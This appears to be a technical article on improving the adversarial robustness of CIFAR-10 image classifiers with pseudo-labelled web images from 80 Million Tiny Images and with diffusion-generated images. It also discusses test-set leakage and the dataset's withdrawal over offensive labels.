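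Systematic errors harmed ordinary training much more. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional point of label error, because the new network mostly reproduced the classifier that had labelled its data. Uesato and colleagues suggest that adversarial training differs because it uses the additional images mainly to learn stability. If a cat has the pseudo-label "dog", the network learns the wrong class, but it also learns to give the same answer for every nearby picture. The online-target version supports this explanation, since it improves robustness without pseudo-labels.

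### Why fixed pseudo-labels beat consistency training

Carmon and colleagues tested whether the web images could improve robustness without pseudo-labels. They kept the full TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 but applied only its stability term to the web images. This is a form of consistency training, which had worked better than self-training for ordinary accuracy. Under tuned PGD, it reached a robust accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training with the same images and architecture. The TRADES network trained without web images had reached 55.4%, so adding half a million images with consistency training improved robust accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points.

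The stability term alone does not train the network to favour one class more strongly. Suppose that partway through training, the network gives an unlabelled photograph of a cat a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog". If it gives the attacked version the same probabilities, the stability term is zero and the photograph contributes nothing more to training. With the fixed pseudo-label "cat", the photograph also adds a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92, which the network can reduce only by giving "cat" a higher probability.

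Carmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. First, their pseudo-labels were mostly right, so they gave the network useful information about classes as well as stability. Second, an adversarially trained network is less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one, so its own predictions are worse training targets. The consistency-trained network reached 83.2% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 96.0% for the labelling network.

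Consistency training can also fail completely, because a network that gives every class a probability of 10% for every unlabelled image is perfectly stable. This happened to Uesato and colleagues when they let training adjust the network's output for the unaltered image as well as for the attacked one. The network learned to give uniform outputs on the unlabelled images, and its accuracy on test images was close to random guessing even without an attack. They avoided the problem by treating the output for the unaltered image as a constant.

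Carmon and colleagues added a penalty on uncertainty to discourage uniform predictions. On a smaller WRN-40-2 network, robust accuracy fell from 53.6% without the penalty to 15.4% with the strongest penalty.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern among their own variants. Fixed targets clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, but the two performed about equally well on SVHN. Combining them worked best overall, perhaps partly because the stability term limits memorisation. The network became robust on nearly 100% of its training images with fixed targets alone, but on less than 80% with the stability term.

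### Why ordinary self-training gives no robustness

Ordinary self-training on the same web images left robust accuracy at 0% because its loss depends only on the network's predictions for the unmodified training images, not for versions altered within the allowed limits. Adding half a million images gives the network more examples to classify correctly, but does not require it to classify altered versions of them correctly.

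In robust self-training, the attack in the third step extends each pseudo-label to the region around its image. Without the attack, the second network learns to reproduce the first network's labels, and the web images raise clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### How web images suppress robust overfitting

When Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy declined towards the end of training while clean accuracy slowly improved, both with their own settings and with those of Zhang and colleagues. With their own settings, the final network scored 50.8% under tuned PGD. Early stopping with Zhang and colleagues' settings gave 54.1%. When they added the 500,000 web images, robust accuracy did not decline, and the network scored 62.5%.

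In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues also found that the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone dropped soon after they lowered the learning rate. The drop disappeared once they added the web images.

A larger training set is harder to memorise, and Uesato and colleagues noticed that their networks underfitted rather than overfitted when trained with web images. Robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so they made the network deeper.

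The protection isn't unlimited. Gowal and colleagues varied the length of training, measured in passes through CIFAR-10:

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 web images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | – | 56.98% |

Web images doubled the best training length and made the extra training help much more, but training for 800 epochs still reduced robust accuracy. The run by Rice and colleagues also ended well below its peak despite using 500,000 web images. Web images therefore seem to delay and weaken robust overfitting without eliminating it.

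### Refining the method

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out which details of adversarial training matter. For the web-image experiments, they started with a WRN-28-10 trained by plain adversarial training on batches split evenly between CIFAR-10 and web images, using the web images and pseudo-labels of Carmon and colleagues. They then changed one thing at a time and tested each network with a combination of AutoAttack's main attacks and MultiTargeted.

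| Change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.41% |
| New selection of 500,000 web images | 59.12% |
| Three CIFAR-10 images to every seven web images | 59.36% |
| TRADES loss | 59.45% |
| SiLU, a smoother activation function | 59.54% |
| Weight averaging | 59.14% |
| Softened pseudo-labels, best setting | 58.10% |
| AutoAugment | 56.57% |
| RandAugment | 52.48% |

Ten repeats of the starting point varied by about ±0.25 points, so each of the successful changes is small but probably real.

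For the new selection, Gowal and colleagues repeated the sourcing process with a different classifier. Its clean accuracy was 95.86%, slightly below the 96.0% of the original labelling network, so the gain of 0.71 points didn't come from a more accurate classifier. They also made sets of other sizes by taking the highest-scoring images in each class. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images and 58.89% with a million, the latter slightly below the result for 500,000. Lower-scoring images are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class, which would explain why the second 500,000 didn't help. Uesato and colleagues had already found that 500,000 web images gave worse results than 200,000, although they selected theirs differently.

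The mixing ratio determines how much weight each kind of image gets. With half-and-half batches, a CIFAR-10 image comes up ten times as often as one of 500,000 web images. With three CIFAR-10 images to every seven web images, it comes up only 4.3 times as often. Raising the share of CIFAR-10 images above half steadily lowered robust accuracy, which fell to 51.79% when they made up nine tenths of each batch, only about a point better than using no web images. With a million web images, three to seven was again the best ratio, 1.32 points better than half-and-half. Some of the apparent harm from the larger set may therefore have come from giving its images too little weight.

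Softening the pseudo-labels moves a little probability from the chosen class to the others, so that a wrong label does less damage. It didn't help at any of the five settings tested, which fits the earlier evidence that label errors weren't what limited robustness.

Gowal and colleagues also compared training with an attack on the margin to training with the usual attack on cross-entropy, again with web images. The two networks scored almost the same against a 40-step PGD attack on the margin, 61.53% and 61.46%. Under the stronger tests, the network trained with the margin attack fell to 55.18% and the other only to 58.41%. The network from Uesato and colleagues was also trained with a margin attack, which is therefore a plausible cause of its sharp fall in robust accuracy under MultiTargeted.

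The five successful changes in the table add up to 4.56 points. A WRN-28-10 that combined them reached 62.76%, a gain of 4.35 points, so their individual gains overlap very little. With a WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87%, the first result above 60% on this benchmark. The same network trained on the original web images reached 65.06%, so the new selection still helped at the larger size.

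### CutMix and the peak of the method

Gowal and colleagues had tried AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply combinations of distortions to the training images, but both reduced robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues had more success with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. They combined it with weight averaging, kept the three-to-seven ratio and trained for 800 epochs.

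| Network and data | Standard crops, robust accuracy | CutMix, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 only | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| WRN-28-10, with web images | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16, with web images | 65.88% | 66.56% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy by about three points without web images. With them, it lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point but raised the larger network's by 0.68 points. The larger network's clean accuracy also rose, from 90.51% to 92.23%. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network didn't have the capacity to benefit from both CutMix and the web images, and that real additional images are more useful than altered copies.

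They supported the second suggestion by measuring how much the additional images differ from those in CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 images, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. For CutMix, which alters training images, the closest match was a training image 84% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For web images, the shares were nearly equal, at 30% and 29%.

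Rebuffi and colleagues set a new record of 66.56% robust accuracy for networks trained with external images. They also trained a WRN-70-16 with CutMix, following the procedure of Carmon and colleagues but replacing the web images with generated ones. This network reached 64.20% without any external photographs.

Much of the method survives with generated images in place of web photographs, as in the work of Huang and colleagues (2026). Networks trained on pseudo-labelled photographs remain on RobustBench as points of comparison. The case for using real unlabelled images is stronger where they are plentiful and expert labels are expensive, and Uesato and colleagues gave medicine as an example.

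## Where the web images came from and how they were filtered

The web images in the 2019 experiments came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was also drawn. Most of its pictures show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and some are copies of CIFAR-10's test images, so both groups had to filter the collection before training.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman wanted to find out how well a program could recognise a picture just by looking up similar ones in a large enough collection. They took 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and entered them into seven search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista. Over eight months they downloaded 97,245,098 images. Removing blank images and repeats under the same noun left 79,302,017. They stored each at 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people could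 still recognise most scenes.

The nouns ranged from streets to US presidents, and many images had little to do with their noun. The collection's creators checked some of the images by hand to measure how often this happened, but only for 78 kinds of animal. The counts in Carmon and colleagues imply that only about 590,000 images, or 0.7% of the collection, have a keyword that also appears in CIFAR-10, and even those keywords are a weak guide to what the images show.

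The collection was still a convenient source. Its images came from the same search engines as CIFAR-10's and were the same size, so they were likely to resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than images from elsewhere.

The shared origin also created a risk of test leakage, where test images end up in the training data. The collection contains CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and may contain more copies of them, because Torralba and colleagues did not remove duplicates that appeared under different nouns. A network trained on a copy of a test image may memorize its label.

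### Selection with an eleventh class

Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to sort images into eleven classes, CIFAR-10's ten and one for everything else. The examples of the eleventh class were a million random images whose keywords do not appear in CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from random ones with 93.8% accuracy. This figure may be slightly too high, because they used CIFAR-10's test images to help choose the checkpoint.

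Carmon and colleagues kept only the images about which the network was most confident, because that accuracy alone would not have kept out enough irrelevant images. If the network had wrongly accepted 6.2% of some 65 million mostly irrelevant images, it would have let in about four million, eight times as many as the final set contains.

Before doing so, they removed every image within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of any test image. Spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, this distance is about 36 colour steps per value. They looked at images beyond this distance and found them substantially different from the test images. The removal discarded about 13.5 million images, or roughly 1,350 per test image, and left 65,807,640 candidates.

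Most of the discarded images can't have been copies. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), which used the same collection to improve ordinary accuracy, removed only about 190,000 images as near-duplicates of three CIFAR datasets. Pixel distance is a crude test for copies because a small airplane against a pale sky is close to almost any other pale, smooth picture, while a copy of a detailed picture can be far from the original if it has been shifted by a few pixels.

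For each class, Carmon and colleagues took the 50,000 remaining candidates that the network assigned to it with the highest confidence. The ordinary ten-class network then supplied the pseudo-labels. In a sample they published, many of the images labelled as frogs or deer visibly show something else.

The collection probably doesn't contain 50,000 frogs. *Out-distribution aware Self-training* accepted at most 12,000 images as frogs, although its method was strict and must have missed some. If there were no other frogs, 38,000 of the 50,000 images labelled "frog" would be mislabelled, or 7.6% of the whole file. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of the file is relevant, so the frog and deer classes could account for most of the errors.

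Carmon et al. thought a more carefully tuned selection network would probably have done better, but chose not to build one for two reasons. Having some irrelevant images made the experiment more like other uses of unlabelled data. They also wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they avoided using a more advanced network for selection than for the final classifier.

### Selection by keyword

Uesato and colleagues selected images whose search keyword named a CIFAR-10 class or a narrower kind of it, as the students who built CIFAR-10 had done. They then used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to check each image against its keyword. For example, the classifier had to label an image found under "ocean liner" as a ship.

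| | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of keywords | Only to find examples of the eleventh class | To select about 2 million images |
| Removal of near-duplicates | By pixel distance, about 13.5 million images | By GIST distance, about 1 million images |
| Ranking | Confidence of an 11-class network | Probability of the keyword's class, which had to exceed 0.5 |
| Classes with too few good images | Less confident images | Repeated images |

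GIST is a short numerical summary of a picture's overall layout. Uesato and colleagues removed images whose GIST summary was within 0.28 of a test image's, then checked a random sample by eye for remaining near-duplicates.

The keyword search produced very uneven classes. About a million of the two million images were for "dog", and only 50,000 were for "deer" or "frog". Uesato and colleagues took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images per class to make sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000. In the largest set, some classes had too few images with a probability above 0.5, so the researchers repeated images at random to make up the number.

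### How much leaked test images can raise a score

In an earlier version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of test images and reported robust accuracies roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher across all experiments than in the corrected version. In the corrected version, a WRN-34-8 trained with 200,000 web images beat the TRADES network by only 0.77 points under the MultiTargeted attack, so test-set leakage can raise measured robustness as much as a real improvement does.

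CIFAR-10 also has some leakage between its training and test sets. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network's internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None of the copies is exact, and most show the same photograph with a change such as a shift in colour or position. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues had put the share at 8%.

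A ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images that had a duplicate in the training set, but misclassified 5.26% of the full test set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and retested six ordinary networks. Error rates rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks changed places in the ranking.

That increase probably overstates the effect of the duplicates. The ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after the replacement, so it misclassified at least 16% of the 325 new images, about three times its usual error rate. The new images therefore seem harder than average. If Barz and Denzler had deleted the duplicates without replacing them, the network's error rate would have risen by at most 0.2 points.

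*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets hardly changed the ordinary accuracy of its networks, which were trained on about 300 million images.

Leakage can raise test scores more for adversarially trained networks, because their accuracy is much higher on training images than on new ones. With a gap of 41 points, as in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the 286 duplicated test images would add about 1.2 points to robust accuracy if they behaved like training images. Every network trained on CIFAR-10 gets this benefit, so comparisons between them are reasonably fair. But copies among the web images help only the networks trained on those images.

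### Mixing in random images

To test how much irrelevant images matter, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their file with random pictures from the collection, keeping the total at 500,000. They trained a smaller network, a WRN-40-2, on each mixture. Trained without any web images, this network reached 52.1% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of selected images. The gain over training without web images was negligible when all the images were random, noticeable when half were selected, and close to its maximum when about 80% were. Even the fully random set did not reduce robust accuracy, but certified accuracy was more sensitive. The version of the method that trains with random noise did worse than its baseline when only 20% of the images, or none, were selected.

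These results limit one explanation of why wrong pseudo-labels do so little harm. Uesato and colleagues suggested that additional images mainly train the network to give stable predictions. If stability around any image were enough, random images should have helped too. The network apparently has to learn stability around images that resemble those in the test set.

Badly chosen images can reduce ordinary accuracy more. *Out-distribution aware Self-training* tested repeated rounds of self-training, in which each new network selects and labels web images for the next. With a standard selection method, the error rate of the large network PyramidNet272 rose from 1.51% to 2.58% over three rounds. A smaller network in the same paper still labelled almost all pictures of people as horses or dogs, even with a stricter selection rule.

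To fix this, they trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on web images that it had not selected. They also used CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, to set a confidence threshold that irrelevant pictures should rarely pass. The error rate of a ResNet-50 then fell from 3.19% to 1.88% over three rounds. With the 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 3.18%. Better selection improved ordinary accuracy, but these experiments did not include adversarial training.

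### The disagreement over 500,000 images

Carmon and colleagues also trained on random subsets of their file. Training with 100,000 images improved robust accuracy by about half as much as training with all 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. Random subsets keep the share of irrelevant images roughly constant, so the comparison isolates the effect of quantity.

They warn against reading a precise trend into these results. With 40,000 web images, the network did worse than the TRADES network trained without any. They suspect that their training settings, which they kept the same for every set size, didn't suit such a small set. They did not try a larger set because the collection contained few other relevant images.

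Uesato and colleagues got a very different result with 500,000 images. The table shows their WRN-34-8 and, for comparison, the published TRADES network:

| Web images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (MultiTargeted) |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

The network trained with the largest set of web images was less robust than the one trained without any, and its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower. When the set grew from 200,000 to 500,000 images, robust accuracy fell by a similar amount under a weaker attack, from 62.18% to 58.04%, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the fall.

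Uesato and colleagues attribute the fall to a larger share of irrelevant images, but they did not test this. The mixing experiment casts doubt on it as a full explanation, because even 500,000 random images did not push robust accuracy below the baseline. Every image Uesato and colleagues used had a matching keyword and a probability above 0.5, so their set should have been much more relevant than a random one. However, the two groups used different networks and losses, and confidently wrong labels may do more harm than random images.

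The repeated images are another possible cause, because they increased the weight of some pictures in the smallest classes, where good examples were already scarce. The network may also have been too small. Uesato and colleagues noticed underfitting with their larger training sets, but they tried deeper networks only with 200,000 images. Neither group tested the effect of the repeats.

Too little training is a less likely cause. With 4,096 web images per batch and more than 22,000 updates, the network trained on each of the 500,000 images at least about 180 times. The network from Carmon and colleagues trained on each of its web images only about ten times. The result with 40,000 images suggests that other settings may have been poorly chosen.

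Carmon and colleagues compare the two papers in an appendix but do not discuss this drop. They list differences in the loss, network size, batch size and image selection, and conclude that there are too many to tell which loss is better. Other researchers later repeated the Carmon group's selection process with a new classifier and found that 500,000 images worked better than 200,000, so using 500,000 images is not harmful in itself. The cause is probably the particular set that Uesato and colleagues used, or how they trained on it. Both groups published their selected images, so training each group's network on the other's set would help show which.

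### The withdrawal of the dataset

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined how several large image collections were built and found that 80 Million Tiny Images used racist and sexist slurs inherited from WordNet as labels for pictures, including pictures of people. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur for Black people, and the collection also contained pornographic pictures taken without consent. Prabhu and Birhane also objected to how the pictures had been gathered. About 23% of the images show people, none of whom had agreed to be included.

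The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reported on 1 July that MIT had taken the collection offline that week after questions from The Register. The collection's makers apologised and said the offensive content was there because images had been collected automatically using nouns from WordNet. They decided against cleaning it up because, they said, even manual inspection could not guarantee finding every offensive image among 80 million such small pictures. They withdrew the collection permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

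*Out-distribution aware Self-training*, which appeared that December, acknowledges the withdrawal but defends continuing with the project. Its method is meant to keep unrelated images, including offensive ones, from influencing what the network learns about each class, and it does not use the original labels.

The 500,000-image file from Carmon and colleagues still circulates. Its pseudo-labels are the ten CIFAR-10 class names, so training on it doesn't involve the slurs, but its images come from the withdrawn collection. The collection's makers asked people to delete copies of it, but the parts of their statement quoted by The Next Web don't mention subsets. CIFAR-10 is also a subset of the collection and remains in general use.

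Researchers who use the file can repeat the final stage of robust self-training with the same images. Without a copy of the full collection, they can't repeat the selection, check which near-duplicates it missed or draw new random images for the mixing experiment. They also can't build a larger or cleaner set from the same source. Images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 don't depend on the withdrawn collection.

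## Training on generated images

A generative model learns to produce new pictures that resemble its training examples. In 2021, researchers began training such models on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and using millions of pictures sampled from them in place of web photographs. By 2023, the best network trained this way was more robust than any trained on web images. This is puzzling, because the generative model was trained only on images that were already available for training the classifier.

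### The pipeline

The most successful generators have been diffusion models. In training, such a model receives real pictures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To produce a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 20 to 250 steps in the main studies. The full pipeline is as follows:

1. Train a generative model on CIFAR-10's training images, or download one that someone else has trained on them.
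2. Sample millions of pictures and store them.
3. Give each picture a class label.
4. Discard the pictures that a classifier finds least convincing (some studies skip this step).
5. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix CIFAR-10 images with generated ones, attacking both.

As with web photographs, the mixing ratio usually determines how much weight each kind of image gets.

An unconditional generator takes no class as input, so an ordinary classifier has to pseudo-label its pictures, as it does for web photographs. A class-conditional generator takes a class as input, and that class becomes the label. Either method can give a wrong label, because the classifier may mislabel a good picture of a cat and the class-conditional generator may produce something like a dog when the requested class was "cat".

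Rebuffi and colleagues used pseudo-labels for their generated images, as did *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). Their labelling network was a WRN-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 95.68%. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) used LaNet, which is more accurate at 99.0%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) instead labelled each image with the class requested from the generator.

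Sehwag and colleagues compared three classifiers with clean accuracies of 98.5% to 99.0% and found that they labelled up to 10% of the generated images differently. Some of these images were hard even for a person to classify. Discarding images that two of the classifiers labelled differently, both with less than 90% confidence, raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 result from each study. The first three used the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), and the fourth used the newer elucidating diffusion model (EDM).

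| Study | Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million | WRN-34-10 | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two scores come from AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. AutoAttack alone gives 64.25% and 66.11%.

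### The first results with DDPM images

Rebuffi and colleagues sampled five million images from a DDPM and kept the 100,000 in each class that the labelling network classified most confidently. CIFAR-10 images made up 30% of each batch. Without CutMix, the generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73% and that of a WRN-70-16 from 57.14% to 63.58%. Real photographs were more useful, and 500,000 of them raised the WRN-28-10 to 63.05%.

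Gowal and colleagues, largely the same team, report identical figures for one million DDPM images, so the two papers probably describe the same networks and shouldn't count as independent evidence. But their descriptions of the images differ. According to the later paper, the team took 100,000 DDPM images per class without filtering them by confidence.

The later paper also increased the number of generated images to 100 million and the training length from 400 to 2,000 epochs. This raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 to 63.38% and that of the WRN-70-16 to 66.10%. A ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, compared with 50.64% without generated images. This made it more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although the WRN-70-16 has over 20 times as many parameters.

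Sehwag and colleagues selected 10 million DDPM-generated images from a pool of 15 million. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10, but those images had a weight of 0.4 in the loss. A WRN-34-10 reached 60.6% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. Some of this gain may come from other differences in training, because they didn't retrain the TRADES network with their own settings. The generated images also raised certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 to 66.2%, above the 63.8% Carmon and colleagues reached with 500,000 web images.

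### Better images, more images and requested labels

Wang and colleagues kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' training procedure but generated the images with EDM instead of DDPM. With one million generated images, 800 epochs and the same batch size, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.96% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with DDPM images. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, a WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%, four points above the best network trained on web images.

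An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whatever their source. In the largest run, 20% of each batch came from CIFAR-10, so the network trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 400 times and on each generated image less than twice on average. Based on the paper's timings, generating the 50 million images would take about 440 GPU-hours, and training the network takes about 2,650.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by varying the number of denoising steps. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on one million images from each setting.

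| Denoising steps | Class-conditional: FID | Robust accuracy | Unconditional: FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

They concluded that a low FID leads to high robust accuracy, but most of the gain came from increasing the number of sampling steps from five to ten. Reducing FID further, from 2.48 to 1.82, added only about half a point, while repeated runs varied by about 0.1. In another test, they improved only the sampling method of an older unconditional diffusion model. FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%.

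Class-conditional images did better than unconditional ones at every number of steps, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. FID can't fully explain this, because the class-conditional images from 10 steps had a worse FID than the unconditional ones from 20 steps but produced a more robust network. Better labels may have helped, although both sets contained only the 20% of images with the highest classifier confidence, which should have removed most labelling errors.

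The number of images mattered much more, up to a point:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

These networks all trained for 400 epochs. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, lengthening training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, a network trained for 800 epochs finished at 44.58%. The main advantage of many millions of images over one million may therefore be that they make very long training worthwhile.

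The best mixture for one million images was 30% CIFAR-10 and 70% generated. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used the same EDM images to train for certified robustness and found that the same ratio worked best. With five million images, 20% CIFAR-10 was slightly better (64.25% compared with 64.05%).

### How a model trained on 50,000 images can add anything

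The benefit of generated images needs explaining because there is none in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Suppose a learner estimates the class mean μ by averaging n labelled examples, then generates new examples around that estimate. As the number of generated examples grows, their average approaches the original estimate, including its errors. Adding even a million of them would therefore make the classifier no more robust. The theorems about unlabelled data don't carry over to generated images because they rely on new independent examples, which would reduce the errors.

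Generated images help only if the generator learns something from the 50,000 images that adversarial training doesn't. What it learns depends on its built-in assumptions about how images vary. Gowal and colleagues compared five generators trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. For each, they trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 mixed with one million generated samples. The same network reaches 54.44% without generated images.

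The simplest generator compressed the pictures to 200 numbers and fitted one Gaussian distribution per class. VDVAE is an autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The table also shows whether each generated picture's closest match was among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images or 10,000 pictures from the same generator.

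| Generator | FID | Closest match: training | Test | Generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

Every generator was trained on the same data, yet the gains range from 0.9 to 6.3 points, so the generator's design must matter a great deal. Even the extremely blurry Gaussian samples helped a little.

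### Coverage of the space between training images

Gowal and colleagues argue that useful generated images must be varied and must complement the training set, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the real images without duplicating them. Ideally, a generated image's closest match would be equally likely to be a training image, a test image or another generated image. The DDPM comes nearest to this ideal, and its images are as often close to test images as to training images. Because the generator never saw the test images, this shows that it was not simply copying its training set. Mixup does much worse, with 90% of its images closest to a training image.

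The measure is rough, and it can't explain why DDPM images were much more useful than StyleGAN2 images, which had almost the same pattern of matches. FID can't explain the difference either, since StyleGAN2 has the better score.

Sehwag and colleagues developed a different measure from a theorem about how robustness carries over from generated to real images. For a classifier h, let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image in distribution D to the nearest input that h misclassifies. If D is the real distribution and D′ the generated one, with the same share of each class, then

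|Rob(h, D′) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ W(D, D′).

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between paired real and generated images of the same class when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. The proof uses the triangle inequality. One route from a real image to a misclassified input goes to the image's generated partner and then follows the partner's shortest route. The real image's shortest route can't be longer than this detour, and the same argument works with the real and generated images swapped.

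Estimating W from samples is hard, so Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. Their measure, ARC, is the area under the curve when the network's accuracy above 50% is plotted against the size of the changes allowed. A ResNet-18 identified DDPM images with 98.3% accuracy without an attack, but could barely tell them from real ones when the attacker was allowed very small changes. DDPM had an ARC of 0.06, StyleGAN 0.32, and five other GANs between 1.09 and 1.55.

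They then trained a ResNet-18 on one million images from each generator, without any CIFAR-10 images, and tested it on CIFAR-10. ARC correctly ranked all seven generators by the resulting robust accuracy. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, better than the 48.7% from CIFAR-10's own training images, while the GANs gave 32.4% to 45.0%. FID predicted robust accuracy poorly, since one GAN with an FID of 4.61 gave 32.4% and another with an FID of 12.96 gave 43.5%.

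The theorem only partly justifies ARC. It proves that W is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC shows that the distributions are far apart, but a low one doesn't prove that they are close. The theorem also concerns the average distance to a mistake, not robust accuracy at 8/255. The evidence that ARC predicts how useful a generator is comes from seven generators, which it ranked correctly.

### Less overfitting

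Wang and colleagues' network lost nine points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and the end of training when they used no generated images. The decline disappeared with 500,000 or more. Rebuffi and colleagues found that one million DDPM images also prevented the decline, but the same number from BigGAN or VDVAE did not, so a larger training set isn't enough by itself to prevent it.

Adding one million EDM images raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 18.2 points. The gain is about half as large when measured against the best epoch of the network trained without them. The images therefore do more than prevent the late decline in robust accuracy, although the early-stopped network had much less time to learn.

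Generated images and distortions of the training images may partly solve the same problem. Wang and colleagues tried Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and a scheme designed for adversarial training, all with one million EDM images. None of them improved robust accuracy over ordinary crops and flips.

### Easier images

Generated images may also help because they are easier to classify than real ones. A network that Gowal and colleagues trained only on one million DDPM images had 5.7 points higher robust accuracy on new DDPM images than on CIFAR-10's test images. Selecting the images by confidence makes them easier still. This explanation would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10's training images improves robustness, since a network has less need to memorise typical images.

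Being easy to classify can't be enough to make generated pictures useful for training, however. BigGAN pictures were much easier, and a network trained only on them scored 51.6 points higher on new BigGAN pictures than on real images. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 43.34%, compared with 58.43% for the network trained on DDPM pictures. Wang and colleagues also suggest that some EDM pictures are hard to classify robustly, because accuracy on the training set fell as they added more generated pictures. That evidence is weak, since a larger training set is harder to memorise even if every picture in it is easy.

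### When generated images do harm

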